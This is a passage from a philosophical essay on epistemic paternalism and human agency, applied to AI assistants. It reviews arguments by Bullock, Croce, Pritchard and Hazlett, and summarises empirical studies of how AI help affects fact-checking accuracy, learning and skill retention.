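Bullock objects that epistemic paternalism violates personal sovereignty, a person's right to decide matters that mainly concern her. Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, replies that sovereignty is only one way to think about autonomy. He draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who also described autonomy as a condition that people can have to varying degrees. This condition involves the ability and opportunity to make rational choices, along with virtues such as good judgement and self-reliance. An interference that violates someone's sovereignty could still leave her more autonomous in this sense.

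In Croce's main example, Sarah grew up in a village where everyone believes that the CIA was behind the 9/11 attacks and the Kennedy assassination. She moves to the city and asks her new friend Mary never to discuss such things. Mary works out why, invites her to dinner, and shows her evidence against the theories, along with articles on how closed communities keep contrary information out. Croce thinks Mary's intervention is justified even if it makes Sarah miserable and damages her relations with her family, because Sarah can now decide for herself how to live.

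Another of his examples supports the conclusion less well. Jerry is shortlisting job applicants and doesn't realise that he is biased against women, so his colleague Kate removes the personal details from the CVs before he sees them. His shortlist will probably be fairer. But Jerry learns nothing about his bias, and it will affect his judgement again the next time he sees CVs with names on them. Kate has made his judgements more reliable, but only Mary has clearly supported her friend's agency. She did it by adding information that Sarah could use to examine her own sources and was free to reject.

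It is dangerous to let the interferer decide who isn't yet autonomous. Croce notes that if Sarah needed Mary's help to become autonomous, perhaps she was never competent to direct her own inquiry, and her case is closer to a child's. He has no clear way to distinguish competent adults from everyone else. Without one, a developer could describe almost any user with unusual opinions as someone who needs rescuing.

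### When agency leads to nothing further

So far, every argument for agency has been about its effects. To find out whether it is also good in itself, we have to compare cases where those effects are the same. Ana and Beth are historians who have studied the same revolution. They have the same true beliefs about it, understand it equally well, and would do equally well on any new question. Ana chose her own sources. Beth thinks she chose hers too, but a librarian secretly removed every book that might have led her in a different direction, and neither historian will ever find out.

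Many people would rather be Ana. A veritist can't explain this preference by saying that agency leads to truth, because Beth believes all the same truths. Ahlstrom puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to add a second basic epistemic good, since a theory with only one is simpler. But a firm preference for Ana's position might seem to meet that burden.

It looks less convincing if we replace the librarian with a burst pipe that destroyed the same books. Beth's choices are just as narrow, and her inquiry takes the same course. Yet few people would say that she is worse off than Ana, and some would say that she was lucky. Apparently the librarian's behaviour was what bothered us before. Someone who values agency can answer that a pipe doesn't direct anyone, and that self-direction just means not being under another person's control. This view is coherent, and Simpson also counts freedom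 from "foreign wills" as part of epistemic autonomy. But it makes the complaint sound moral. The librarian has wronged Beth, and it doesn't follow that her beliefs or her understanding are any worse.

The astrologer has directed her own studies for thirty years, while her neighbour picked up the same false beliefs from newspaper horoscopes. If agency were a basic epistemic good, the astrologer should be at least slightly better off than her neighbour, but it is hard to see how she is. The case of the burst pipe also counts against the view that agency adds value only to true beliefs, much as Sosa thinks competence does.

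One part of agency, the choice of questions, does resist this treatment. On Ahlstrom's measure, a true belief counts only if it answers a question on the person's agenda. Suppose the librarian had also got Beth to study trade when she wanted to study religion. We couldn't then say that her inquiry had gone as well as Ana's without first deciding whose questions to count. Other people may sometimes choose a better method for raising a person's score, but the choice of questions determines what the score measures. Even so, this doesn't show that choosing is good in itself, because Ahlstrom counts whatever questions are on the person's agenda, regardless of how they got there.

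### Agency as a standard for assistants

Developers and researchers have started to think that AI assistants should support human agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt to measure this support, tested 25 language models on six behaviours. It defines human agency broadly, as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting in one's environment, so only some of the behaviours concern inquiry.

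For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 that were varied and of good quality. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the replies by deducting points from ten.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd preference, such as one for palindromes, ahead of an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
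| Correct misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph that contains one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision for them | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

In one test of whether an assistant encourages learning, a statistics student asks why adjusted R-squared, a measure of how well her model fits the data, falls as she adds variables. She wants the assistant to guide her to the answer without explaining it directly. One reply, which asks what the measure penalises and suggests adding random variables to a small dataset to see what happens, got full marks. Another, which explains the answer, lost seven points for giving the solution, five for leaving her nothing to work out,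 four for asking no guiding questions and two for offering no direction for future learning. It scored zero, the minimum.

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. They also did best at leaving important decisions to the user, with 59.5%, while xAI's models scored 17.8%. Progress between generations was uneven. The newest models asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 12.7% on social boundaries, where versions of Claude 3.5 had scored around 90%. The newest models in the study included GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, which their developers have since replaced, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants.

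Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people mark 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human mark was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The automatic marks are therefore a reasonably good guide to average opinion, but people disagree a lot about what supporting agency looks like.

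In the learning test, the student has asked not to be told the answer, so an assistant can score well just by doing what she says. The test doesn't show what the assistant would do for a student who asked for the answer outright, when helping her learn would conflict with respecting her choice. The misinformation test cites Elgin's work on epistemic agency, but an assistant passes it by supplying a correction, without the user having to examine anything. Each test also consists of a single message from an invented user. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this and call for randomised trials, since the scores can't show whether real people end up directing more of their own inquiry.

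OpenAI's public commitments appeal to agency in two ways. The value of human agency in the October 2026 Model Spec concerns people's ability to think and act for themselves, which is close to Feinberg's idea of autonomy as a condition. But the Spec also makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and treats people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value. OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends having models follow instructions on the grounds that the company values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom", which is closer to personal sovereignty. A student who tells an assistant to write her essay exercises her sovereignty but may weaken her ability to think for herself. To know how often that happens, OpenAI would need to measure what users can do afterwards as well as whether the model did what they asked.

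Anthropic addresses this problem by asking what the user would want on reflection. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that the company intends its model Claude to have. They want Claude to encourage independent thinking and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. They accept some reliance, since someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming. Whether her reliance on Claude is acceptable depends on whether she would endorse it if she thought about it. They also accept that people can reasonably trust sources they can't check, such as a doctor or an encyclopaedia, as long as the source is reliable and their trust depends on that reliability. This allows Ruth's kind of deference but not Dan's. But a single request rarely shows what someone would endorse on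 reflection, and the constitution provides no test for it.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* recommends that an assistant support a person's reasoning instead of doing it for her. If a user shares her notes and wants help with her reasoning, the assistant might ask what she thinks of their structure before offering to turn them into an essay. The paper proposes evaluating assistants over a series of actions, for example on whether they notice a false assumption in a question and challenge it respectfully. It also acknowledges that a loss of skill may take years to appear, and that the assistant that caused it will have changed by then.

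Grading the assistant's conduct would also miss the difference between a user who chooses to defer and one who no longer bothers to think. If Ruth and Dan each ask whether the reservoir is nearly empty, read "false" and close the app, their conversations are identical. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to give the assistant a wrong answer to pass on, or switch to a subject it handles badly, and see which user noticed.

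## Why should a gain in belief or understanding count as a gain for the person?

Suppose a researcher gives an assistant a wrong answer to pass on to Ruth and Dan, and only Ruth notices the error. Ruth has done better by any epistemic measure, but whether her life goes better for it is a separate question. Anyone who wants to interfere with Dan's inquiry to make him more like Ruth has to answer that question, because interfering takes away some of his freedom to inquire as he likes.

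### Good by a standard

In his answer to the swamping problem, Pritchard distinguished epistemic value from what he calls the value of the epistemic. Something has epistemic value when it does well by epistemic standards. The value of the epistemic is the practical or ethical value that epistemic states such as knowledge may have. A belief could have either kind of value without the other.

Pritchard asks whether epistemic success is more like ethical goodness or more like success at train-spotting. Almost any activity has its own standards, and a good train-spotter has an excellent memory for trains, a lot of commitment and sharp eyes. But doing well by such standards doesn't make anything good without qualification, just as being big for a flea doesn't make a flea big. An ethically good action is good without qualification, at least to some extent, so it counts for something when we weigh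 everything that matters.

The answer matters because liberty is an ethical good. If a true belief is good only in the way a trainspotter's full notebook of engine numbers is good, it is hard to see why anyone should lose any liberty to gain one.

In reply, Pritchard imagines an action that promotes true belief and does no other good. He thinks this would still be some reason to call the action good, whereas making someone a more cunning serial killer would be no reason to call an action good. He accepts that many people will find this unpersuasive. The comparison is also too easy, because serial killing is evil. If an action made someone a slightly better train-spotter and did nothing else, many people would say it was nice for her if she liked trains, and they might say much the same about a stray true belief.

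### Three reasons to correct someone's judgement

Pritchard next imagines that biases distort people's judgements about providing for their old age, and that officials could subtly steer people to the right judgements without asking anyone. He distinguishes three kinds of paternalism by the officials' reason for doing this.

| Kind of paternalism | Why the officials want people to judge correctly |
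|---|---|
| Quasi-epistemic | People will be better provided for when they retire |
| Robust epistemic | Judging correctly is good by epistemic standards, even if nothing else comes of it |
| Modest epistemic | The epistemic gain is worth having for itself, partly because it has value of another kind, such as a place in a good life |

He sets the quasi-epistemic kind aside because it raises the same issues as any other paternalism. The robust kind is the hardest to defend. Its defenders have to show both that epistemic success is good without qualification and that it is good enough to make up for the lost freedom.

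The modest kind is easier to defend as long as it promotes more than true belief, though its benefits must still outweigh its drawbacks. On Pritchard's view, understanding is an achievement that belongs to a flourishing life, so there is a stronger case for calling it good without qualification than there is for true belief. Understanding may also help people use their freedom later, since someone who understands her options is better able to choose between them.

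His own example shows how narrow this advantage is. The officials might get people to save enough by reordering the options on a form. Many people would then judge correctly, but hardly anyone would understand pensions better. Modest paternalism better supports making people sit through an explanation of compound growth. At 5% a year, £100 saved at 25 grows to about £704 by 65, while £100 saved at 45 grows to £265. Someone who understands why can work out for herself what a late start will cost her.

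### Bullock's dilemma

Bullock asks every defender of epistemic paternalism what makes an epistemic improvement valuable. She considers two answers and thinks both lead to trouble.

One answer is that a gain in belief or understanding contributes to the person's well-being. Epistemic paternalism is then a form of ordinary paternalism, and its defenders have no good reason to limit themselves to improving beliefs. Bullock compares them to people who would allow interference only for the sake of dental health. They would also have to accept interference that makes beliefs worse whenever that does more for well-being. For example, a patient who hears about a drug's side effects may suffer them because she expects to (the nocebo effect), and a sugar pill may relieve pain because the patient thinks it is a real drug. Officials who exaggerate the dangers of marijuana might keep some people away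 from it. Bullock doesn't claim that the exaggeration works, and notes that it may do more harm than good. But she argues that if it did improve people's lives, a paternalist who cared about well-being couldn't object to it merely because it left them with false beliefs.

The other answer is that epistemic improvements are valuable in themselves, whatever they do for well-being. This keeps epistemic paternalism distinct but makes it hard to justify. Bullock imagines playing physics lectures to you while you sleep, so that you learn quantum mechanics without noticing. You have no interest in the subject, and knowing it makes no difference to your life. You have gained knowledge, but you would be right to complain, and she thinks this would be true even if you had wanted to learn the subject.

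Pritchard's modest paternalism gives the first of these answers, because it values understanding partly as an ingredient of a good life. He can say that his paternalist values people's understanding for its own sake. But a good life has other ingredients, and he would still have to explain why understanding should take priority over, say, peace of mind when the two conflict.

### An unwanted test result

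Bullock describes a woman, Daphne, who may have as much as a one-in-four chance of having a child with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited illness. She takes a genetic test but becomes pregnant before she hears the result, and decides she no longer wants to know. She prepares for a sick child and grows more anxious as the months pass. Her doctor has the result, which shows she doesn't carry the trait, so her child can't have the disease.

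Most people would probably agree with Bullock that the doctor should tell Daphne, despite her wish not to know. But that judgment must rest mostly on the relief the news would bring her, rather than on the value of a true belief. Suppose the test had instead shown that Daphne does carry the trait, and suppose she has ruled out any further tests and is already making every preparation she would make if she knew. The doctor could give her an equally true answer to the same question, and the epistemic gain would be about the same, yet far fewer people would want the doctor to insist on it.

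Some people would say she should know either way, perhaps because the result matters to her sister or to any later children, but that reason also concerns somebody's well-being. It is hard to find a case in which an unwanted truth seems worth forcing on a competent adult just because it is true.

### Is true belief good for the believer?

The objection that paternalists may have to make people's beliefs worse is more serious if false beliefs often do people good. In *A Luxury of the Understanding*, Hazlett (2015) summarises his 2013 book of the same name, which defends the view that true belief is only sometimes good for the person who has it. His first example is Karen, a tennis player who overrates her ability and is better off because this gives her confidence. Social psychologists call the tendency to overrate oneself self-enhancement bias. Hazlett thinks unrealistic optimism is best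 for many people, because their well-being also depends on satisfaction, motivation and the ability to cope with setbacks.

Karen's optimism may help her win a match on Saturday but do her great harm if she gives up her job to turn professional. An AI assistant that praised her serve would have no way of knowing how she would use the praise.

Hazlett goes further and says that true belief isn't even *generally* good for the believer. Beliefs about bus times and medicine doses seem to count against this, since mistakes about them rarely help anyone. But many true beliefs, such as one about the twelfth item on a café menu, make no difference to a person's life. If we add these to the harmful truths, the stronger claim becomes fairly plausible.

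Critics reply that self-enhancement looks beneficial only on a mistaken theory of well-being, such as hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain ultimately matter. Hazlett answers that friendship and morality also sometimes require us to think better of people than the facts warrant, and few philosophers deny that friendship and morality contribute to a good life. But loyalty may only require us to demand more evidence than other people would before believing something bad about a friend. We would still sometimes hold on to a false belief for longer than they would, so a weaker version of Hazlett's point still holds.

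Hazlett's natural opponent is an objective-list theorist, who holds that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven such goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. On a theory like this, Karen's mistake makes her worse off in one respect even if she never discovers it, and a gain in knowledge is itself a gain for the person. Pritchard's claim that understanding is part of a flourishing life supports much the same conclusion, but only for understanding.

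Putting knowledge on the list doesn't settle whether Karen is better off with her false belief, because tennis is a form of play, which is also on the list. Finnis holds that none of the seven goods outranks the others, so his theory gives no way to compare a little self-knowledge with a better tennis season. He also thinks that some truths are more worth knowing than others. An objective-list theorist can therefore agree with Hazlett that Karen is better off overall with her false belief, and still hold that she has lost something.

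Hazlett raises a puzzle about his own view that true belief is often not worth having. Some people always want the truth, whatever it does for them. On his view they seem to be making a mistake, but it is implausible that they should stop wanting it. One solution is to say that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. True belief would then be good for those people because they want it, and knowing the same fact could be good for one patient and worthless to another. A doctor would usually have to ask a patient whether she wants the truth, and a doctor who asks and then respects the answer is no longer acting paternalistically.

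### What could outweigh a refusal?

Patrick Bondy accepts that epistemic paternalism is a branch of ordinary paternalism and doesn't think this is a problem. In his example, as Bernal and Axtell report it, a legislator has been avoiding a scientific report on climate change, and a colleague corners her during a coffee break with a short summary. The colleague aims at an epistemic good, but the reason for promoting it is its further effects. The example is convincing mainly because legislators have a duty to be informed. As in Goldman's jury case, most of the benefit goes to other people. Bondy's reply also doesn't answer Bullock's other cases, since anyone who promotes true beliefs for their effects should sometimes promote false ones.

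Croce argues instead that an epistemic gain can outweigh a person's refusal if it makes her more autonomous. This rules out the physics lectures, which don't help the sleeper run her own life. It still allows Mary to show Sarah the evidence against her village's conspiracy theories, but the justification seems to be Sarah's autonomy. If the evidence had made Sarah's beliefs more accurate without making her freer, Croce would have no argument for showing it to her.

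Jackson agrees that a person's right to decide almost always outweighs epistemic gains, but she thinks nudges are an exception. A school canteen has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. Similarly, anyone who presents several pieces of information has to put one first, and may as well choose the order that helps the audience most. This is probably the best defence of steering by an AI assistant that describes twelve trials, since choosing one order over another takes nothing away from the reader, but it doesn't justify leaving out a trial when there was room for it.

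She also separates whether an interference is right, all things considered, from whether it promotes epistemic goods on balance. Bullock's dilemma concerns the moral case for interfering, so even if her argument succeeds, the sleeper has still learnt some physics.

### The alignment condition

In his 2013 book, Ahlstrom-Vij tries to avoid weighing epistemic benefits against other things, because it is often unclear how to compare them. Bullock quotes a passage in which Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government with complete control over the media and schools. It could make everyone use the most reliable methods, which might greatly improve their beliefs, but there could be very strong non-epistemic reasons against giving any government so much power.

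His alignment condition considers only the direction of such non-epistemic reasons, each of which must either favour the interference too or be neutral. Jackson notes that the condition concerns reasons that actually count for or against the interference, whatever the interferer's motives. He combines it with a burden-of-proof condition, which requires would-be interferers to show from the available evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives. According to Croce, he holds that the two conditions together are enough to justify an interference, but admits that alignment isn't strictly necessary.

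This admission partly answers one of Bullock's objections. Bullock points out that Daphne's refusal is a reason against telling her, so the condition isn't met, although telling her seems right. If alignment isn't necessary, the doctor may still be justified on other grounds. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that such cases exist but thinks they are unusual. Bullock replies that they are everywhere, because a competent adult's right to decide for herself counts against *every* interference meant for her own good. If Bullock is right, no such interference meets the condition, so the condition can't justify any of them. It might still be useful for choices that somebody has to make anyway, such as the order of a list.

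We also can't apply the condition until someone chooses a measure of epistemic benefit. Take the user who rightly believes that a drug shortens an illness, and the large trial that found no benefit because its patients took the drug too late. The assistant's developers are considering leaving the trial out. Suppose that the user will take the drug promptly whether or not she hears about the trial, and set aside her right to decide, so that no non-epistemic reasons bear on their choice.

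| Measure | Epistemic reason | Does leaving the trial out meet the alignment condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of true beliefs | For leaving it out, because she is more likely to keep her true belief | Yes |
| Understanding | Against, because the trial could help her see why timing matters | No |
| Epistemic agency | Against, because she can't weigh evidence that she never sees | No |

The burden-of-proof condition depends on the measure in the same way, since the developers have to show that users will benefit. They could have excellent evidence that users who never hear about the trial have more true beliefs without having shown that those users understand the drug. But if tests showed that the same version of the answer did best on every measure, the developers wouldn't have to choose a measure.

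## Do accuracy, understanding and independent judgement come apart when people use AI?

An AI assistant can make people much more accurate while they use it without making them better at judging things alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 adults in the United States and Britain to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Each person took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct answer, and then judged them again. They ended each session by judging four new items without help.

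The chatbot raised accuracy on the items people discussed with it by about 21 percentage points on average. But when people judged new items alone just after talking to it, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of this fall came from people judging fake items to be real.

This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first appears. Accuracy on the items people judged at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be chance. People apparently learned nothing lasting from the chatbot, but most of the harm seems to have worn off between sessions.

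Rani and colleagues also had no comparison group that judged news for a month without a chatbot. People may have come to rely on the chatbot, or they may just have been less willing to concentrate at the end of their third 40-minute session than at the end of their first. The sample was small. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. With only four new items per session, one extra mistake lowered a person's score by 25 points. The chatbot was unusually reliable because the researchers had removed the 6 items out of 55 it got wrong.

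### Changing a belief and improving judgement

Corrections from an AI system can last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Participants first described the theory and their evidence for it, and the model tailored its arguments to what they had written (MIT Sloan). Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

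A fall of 20% would take someone from 80% confidence in a false theory to 64%. She would still believe it, but her Brier score would improve from 0.64 to about 0.41.

In follow-up work that Rani and colleagues describe, the effect disappeared when researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. This suggests that people were responding to the evidence, in which case their new beliefs were probably better justified as well as more accurate. A later experiment, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method on theories that were just forming. It involved 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Those with conspiratorial views had a five-turn conversation with a model designed to weaken those views.

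None of this conflicts with the results on news items. Costello and colleagues mainly measured belief in the theory people had discussed, whereas the 15-point fall concerned items people had never seen before. Costello and colleagues also found that belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell, which is a kind of transfer, but becoming more doubtful of conspiracy theories is different from becoming better at telling real news from fake.

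### Letting the system check, or checking for yourself

*Althea* describes an experiment with 961 American adults that tested both outcomes and compared automated, human-centred and hybrid fact-checking. In the automated condition, called Summary, the system gave people a verdict on each claim, with sources. In the human-centred condition, Self-search, people checked the claim themselves using the websites and tools they would normally use. In the hybrid condition, Exploratory, they chose how the system should examine the claim, for example by looking into its source or setting out the arguments on each side, and gave provisional judgements of their own as they went. A fourth group, Random News, read unrelated news.

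All participants judged a set of claims immediately afterwards. About ten days later, those who returned took a second test without the system. For most groups, this test included five of the earlier claims and five new ones, but the Self-search group saw only the five new ones.

| Condition | Correct straight afterwards | Correct on the same claims ten days later | Correct on new claims ten days later |
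|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Random News | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Both AI groups did best at first, but most of their advantage was gone ten days later, even on claims that people had already checked. The Random News group also got worse on the repeated claims, by about 9 points, so the AI can't account for the whole decline. The AI groups fell by 17 to 19 points more than the Random News group.

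These corrections faded much faster than those in the conspiracy study, possibly because Costello and colleagues' participants were discussing theories they already believed, whereas *Althea*'s participants were checking claims assigned to them. Olsson, in defending the stability of knowledge, suggested that people keep better track of their reasons when they have a stake in a belief.

People who had used the AI did about as well on new claims as people who had read unrelated news, with no measurable improvement or clear decline in their ability to check claims. The margin of error on these comparisons is roughly 8 points either way, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

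The Self-search group's 77% is the most striking result but also the least secure. The researchers recruited this group later instead of randomly assigning people to it alongside the others, and only 46% of its members returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Dropout could explain the group's entire lead over Random News, which averaged about 61%, only if the people who left would have averaged about 47%, 30 points below those who stayed. That is a large gap, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole lead. *Althea* also reports that Self-search stays ahead of both AI conditions under worst-case assumptions about dropout.

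Self-search participants had also practised without Althea, just as they were later tested, which may have helped them. Some of them may have asked a chatbot, since they could use any tool and the researchers didn't log which ones they used. The study therefore compares using Althea with running one's own check, which isn't quite the same as comparing work with and without AI.

The hybrid condition did no better than the automated one, which counts against the view that involving people in the reasoning is enough to teach them. Exploratory participants were still using a wider range of checking strategies ten days later, but this didn't make them more accurate. It isn't entirely clear how much reasoning the system left to them, because *Althea* describes the exploratory condition in one place as withholding the verdict and in another as giving people one after they had reviewed the evidence.

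### Answers, hints and explanations

Trials of people using AI to learn a subject show a similar gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI. In a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI.

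A third group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of students without AI, and their exam scores were not detectably lower. Because the researchers assigned students to the two versions at random, this is good evidence that the design of an assistant affects what people learn from it. But the group's exam scores were not clearly higher either, so their practice scores also greatly exaggerated how much they had learnt.

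*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants in the AI groups could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
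|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone bad at fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers, so more weak students may have remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before any help was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

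Giving up explains only part of the gap. In the first experiment, people who had used AI gave up more often, but they also did worse on the problems they tried. They attempted 80% of the final problems and solved 57%, so they were right on about 71% of those they attempted, compared with 83% for the other group.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. All of these groups had done about equally well on the initial test, so differences in skill don't obviously explain the result. But participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for answers may care less about fractions. Liu and colleagues tested everyone within minutes of removing the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the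 effect would last until the next day.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software developers who needed to extend a skill they already had. The developers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or finished code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without help. Anthropic's summary gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, although the difference reported in the paper, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

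The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which was probably good practice. This matters if people are expected to check an AI system's work, since much of checking is finding mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four developers who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, roughly the same as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are too small to prove much, and the developers had again chosen their own approach. Still, measuring how much someone uses an assistant can be misleading, since the four and the two both let it write their code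 but scored very differently.

### Being slower without being less accurate

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order according to five rules. After a first round without help, some participants could give up either a small or a large number of bonus points to learn an object's position, while others had no help available. A computer program supplied the positions and was always right. Everyone then did a final round alone.

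Because Wu and colleagues set the price of help at random, comparing the three groups is a fair test of how access to cheap or expensive help affects people. In the final round, all three groups were equally accurate. The group offered cheap help was slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group never offered help. In Ahlstrom's terms, the cheap-help group was as reliable as the others, but it would answer fewer questions in a fixed time, so its question-answering power would be lower.

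The paper gives more prominence to a comparison between people who asked for help and people who didn't. In the final round, those who had asked placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. This comparison is not randomised. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask, and 42 of the 75 who didn't ask had never had the option.

A statistical model that adjusted for initial ability found no link between the number of requests for help and later improvement. It did find that people who worked longer on each puzzle before asking improved more. This fits the pattern in the programming study, but it is also only a correlation. Most participants got better at the puzzles whichever group they were in, so any harm from easily available help was that people learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had.

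### How long the effects last, and where they don't appear

Few trials follow people for more than a few weeks. In Barcaui's trial, which Fan reviews, 120 participants took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who studied in the traditional way.

Larger studies cover longer periods but can't control who uses AI. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a diagram on screen. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by about 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, their odds of answering a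 word problem correctly also fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take a student from 70% of answers correct to about 64%.

The supervised tests make this more convincing, because students couldn't use AI while taking them. In unsupervised tests, their results on word problems improved instead. But Rismanchian and colleagues never observed students using a chatbot, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be from 2% to 44%. The study supports the conclusion that AI has reduced learning on this platform, but it doesn't show precisely by how much.

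Other studies found no later loss, or found a gain. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another trial, Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided their attempts but left the task to them. Their skill improved by nearly one standard deviation on most of the measures.

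*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a third pattern, found in Karny and colleagues' 2024 study of a fast-changing decision task. People did better with AI, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit afterwards. Trattner also describes a 2025 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people recommended exercise for others. Some received contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made. One might say why swimming would suit someone with a bad knee better than running. People who received these explanations then made better decisions on their own than people whose explanations covered only the AI's choice. This comparison was between two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show that either is better than practising without AI.

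Together, these results count against any general claim that AI help weakens people's judgement. The losses are clearest where an assistant gives finished answers to people who are still learning how to find them. Explanations and feedback on people's own attempts have produced better results, though usually in studies where people chose how to use the assistant. The *Althea* experiment suggests that a more interactive design does not always help.

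### Separating correction, transfer and change over time

Trattner argues that these studies often seem to disagree because they compare different things. Correcting a belief, improving someone's judgement of new claims and changing their abilities over several weeks are separate effects, and each needs its own comparison. The paper proposes a protocol for experiments on fact-checking that would keep them apart:

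1. Everyone judges some claims without AI, so that the researchers know how good they are to begin with.
2. The researchers randomly assign people to one of four activities: practising with an AI that gives its verdict first, practising with an AI that shows evidence and asks for a judgement before giving its verdict, checking claims without AI, or doing something unrelated.
3. People in the two AI groups judge fresh claims, with the AI switched on or off at random.
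4. One to two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI.

The third step gives what Trattner calls the Tool-Removal Cost, which is accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it at that moment. The fourth gives the Epistemic Transfer Effect, which is later accuracy after practising with AI minus later accuracy after one of the other activities. The Tool-Removal Cost may be large just because the tool is very good, so a large value doesn't mean that anyone has lost a skill.

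The Epistemic Transfer Effect depends heavily on what AI use is compared with. In Trattner's example, people later get 70% right after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after doing something unrelated. Practising with AI then has an effect of 10 points compared with not practising but zero compared with practising alone, so people learnt something from it, but no more than they would have learnt by themselves. The Summary condition in the *Althea* experiment had worse effects, of about −1 point compared with reading unrelated news and −16 compared with Self-search, although the second figure doesn't come from a randomised comparison.

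Finding no significant difference between two groups does not show that they are equal. Trattner therefore asks researchers to decide in advance what size of difference would be too small to matter. If they chose 5 points, *Althea*'s margin of error of about 8 points would be too wide to show that using the AI was equivalent to reading the news.

Measuring change over time requires tests of equal difficulty at each date and a group that follows the same schedule without AI. Rani and colleagues' study had no such group, so its 15-point fall is hard to interpret. The experiments on fractions and programming included people who worked without AI, but tested everyone almost immediately, so they can't show what people retain.

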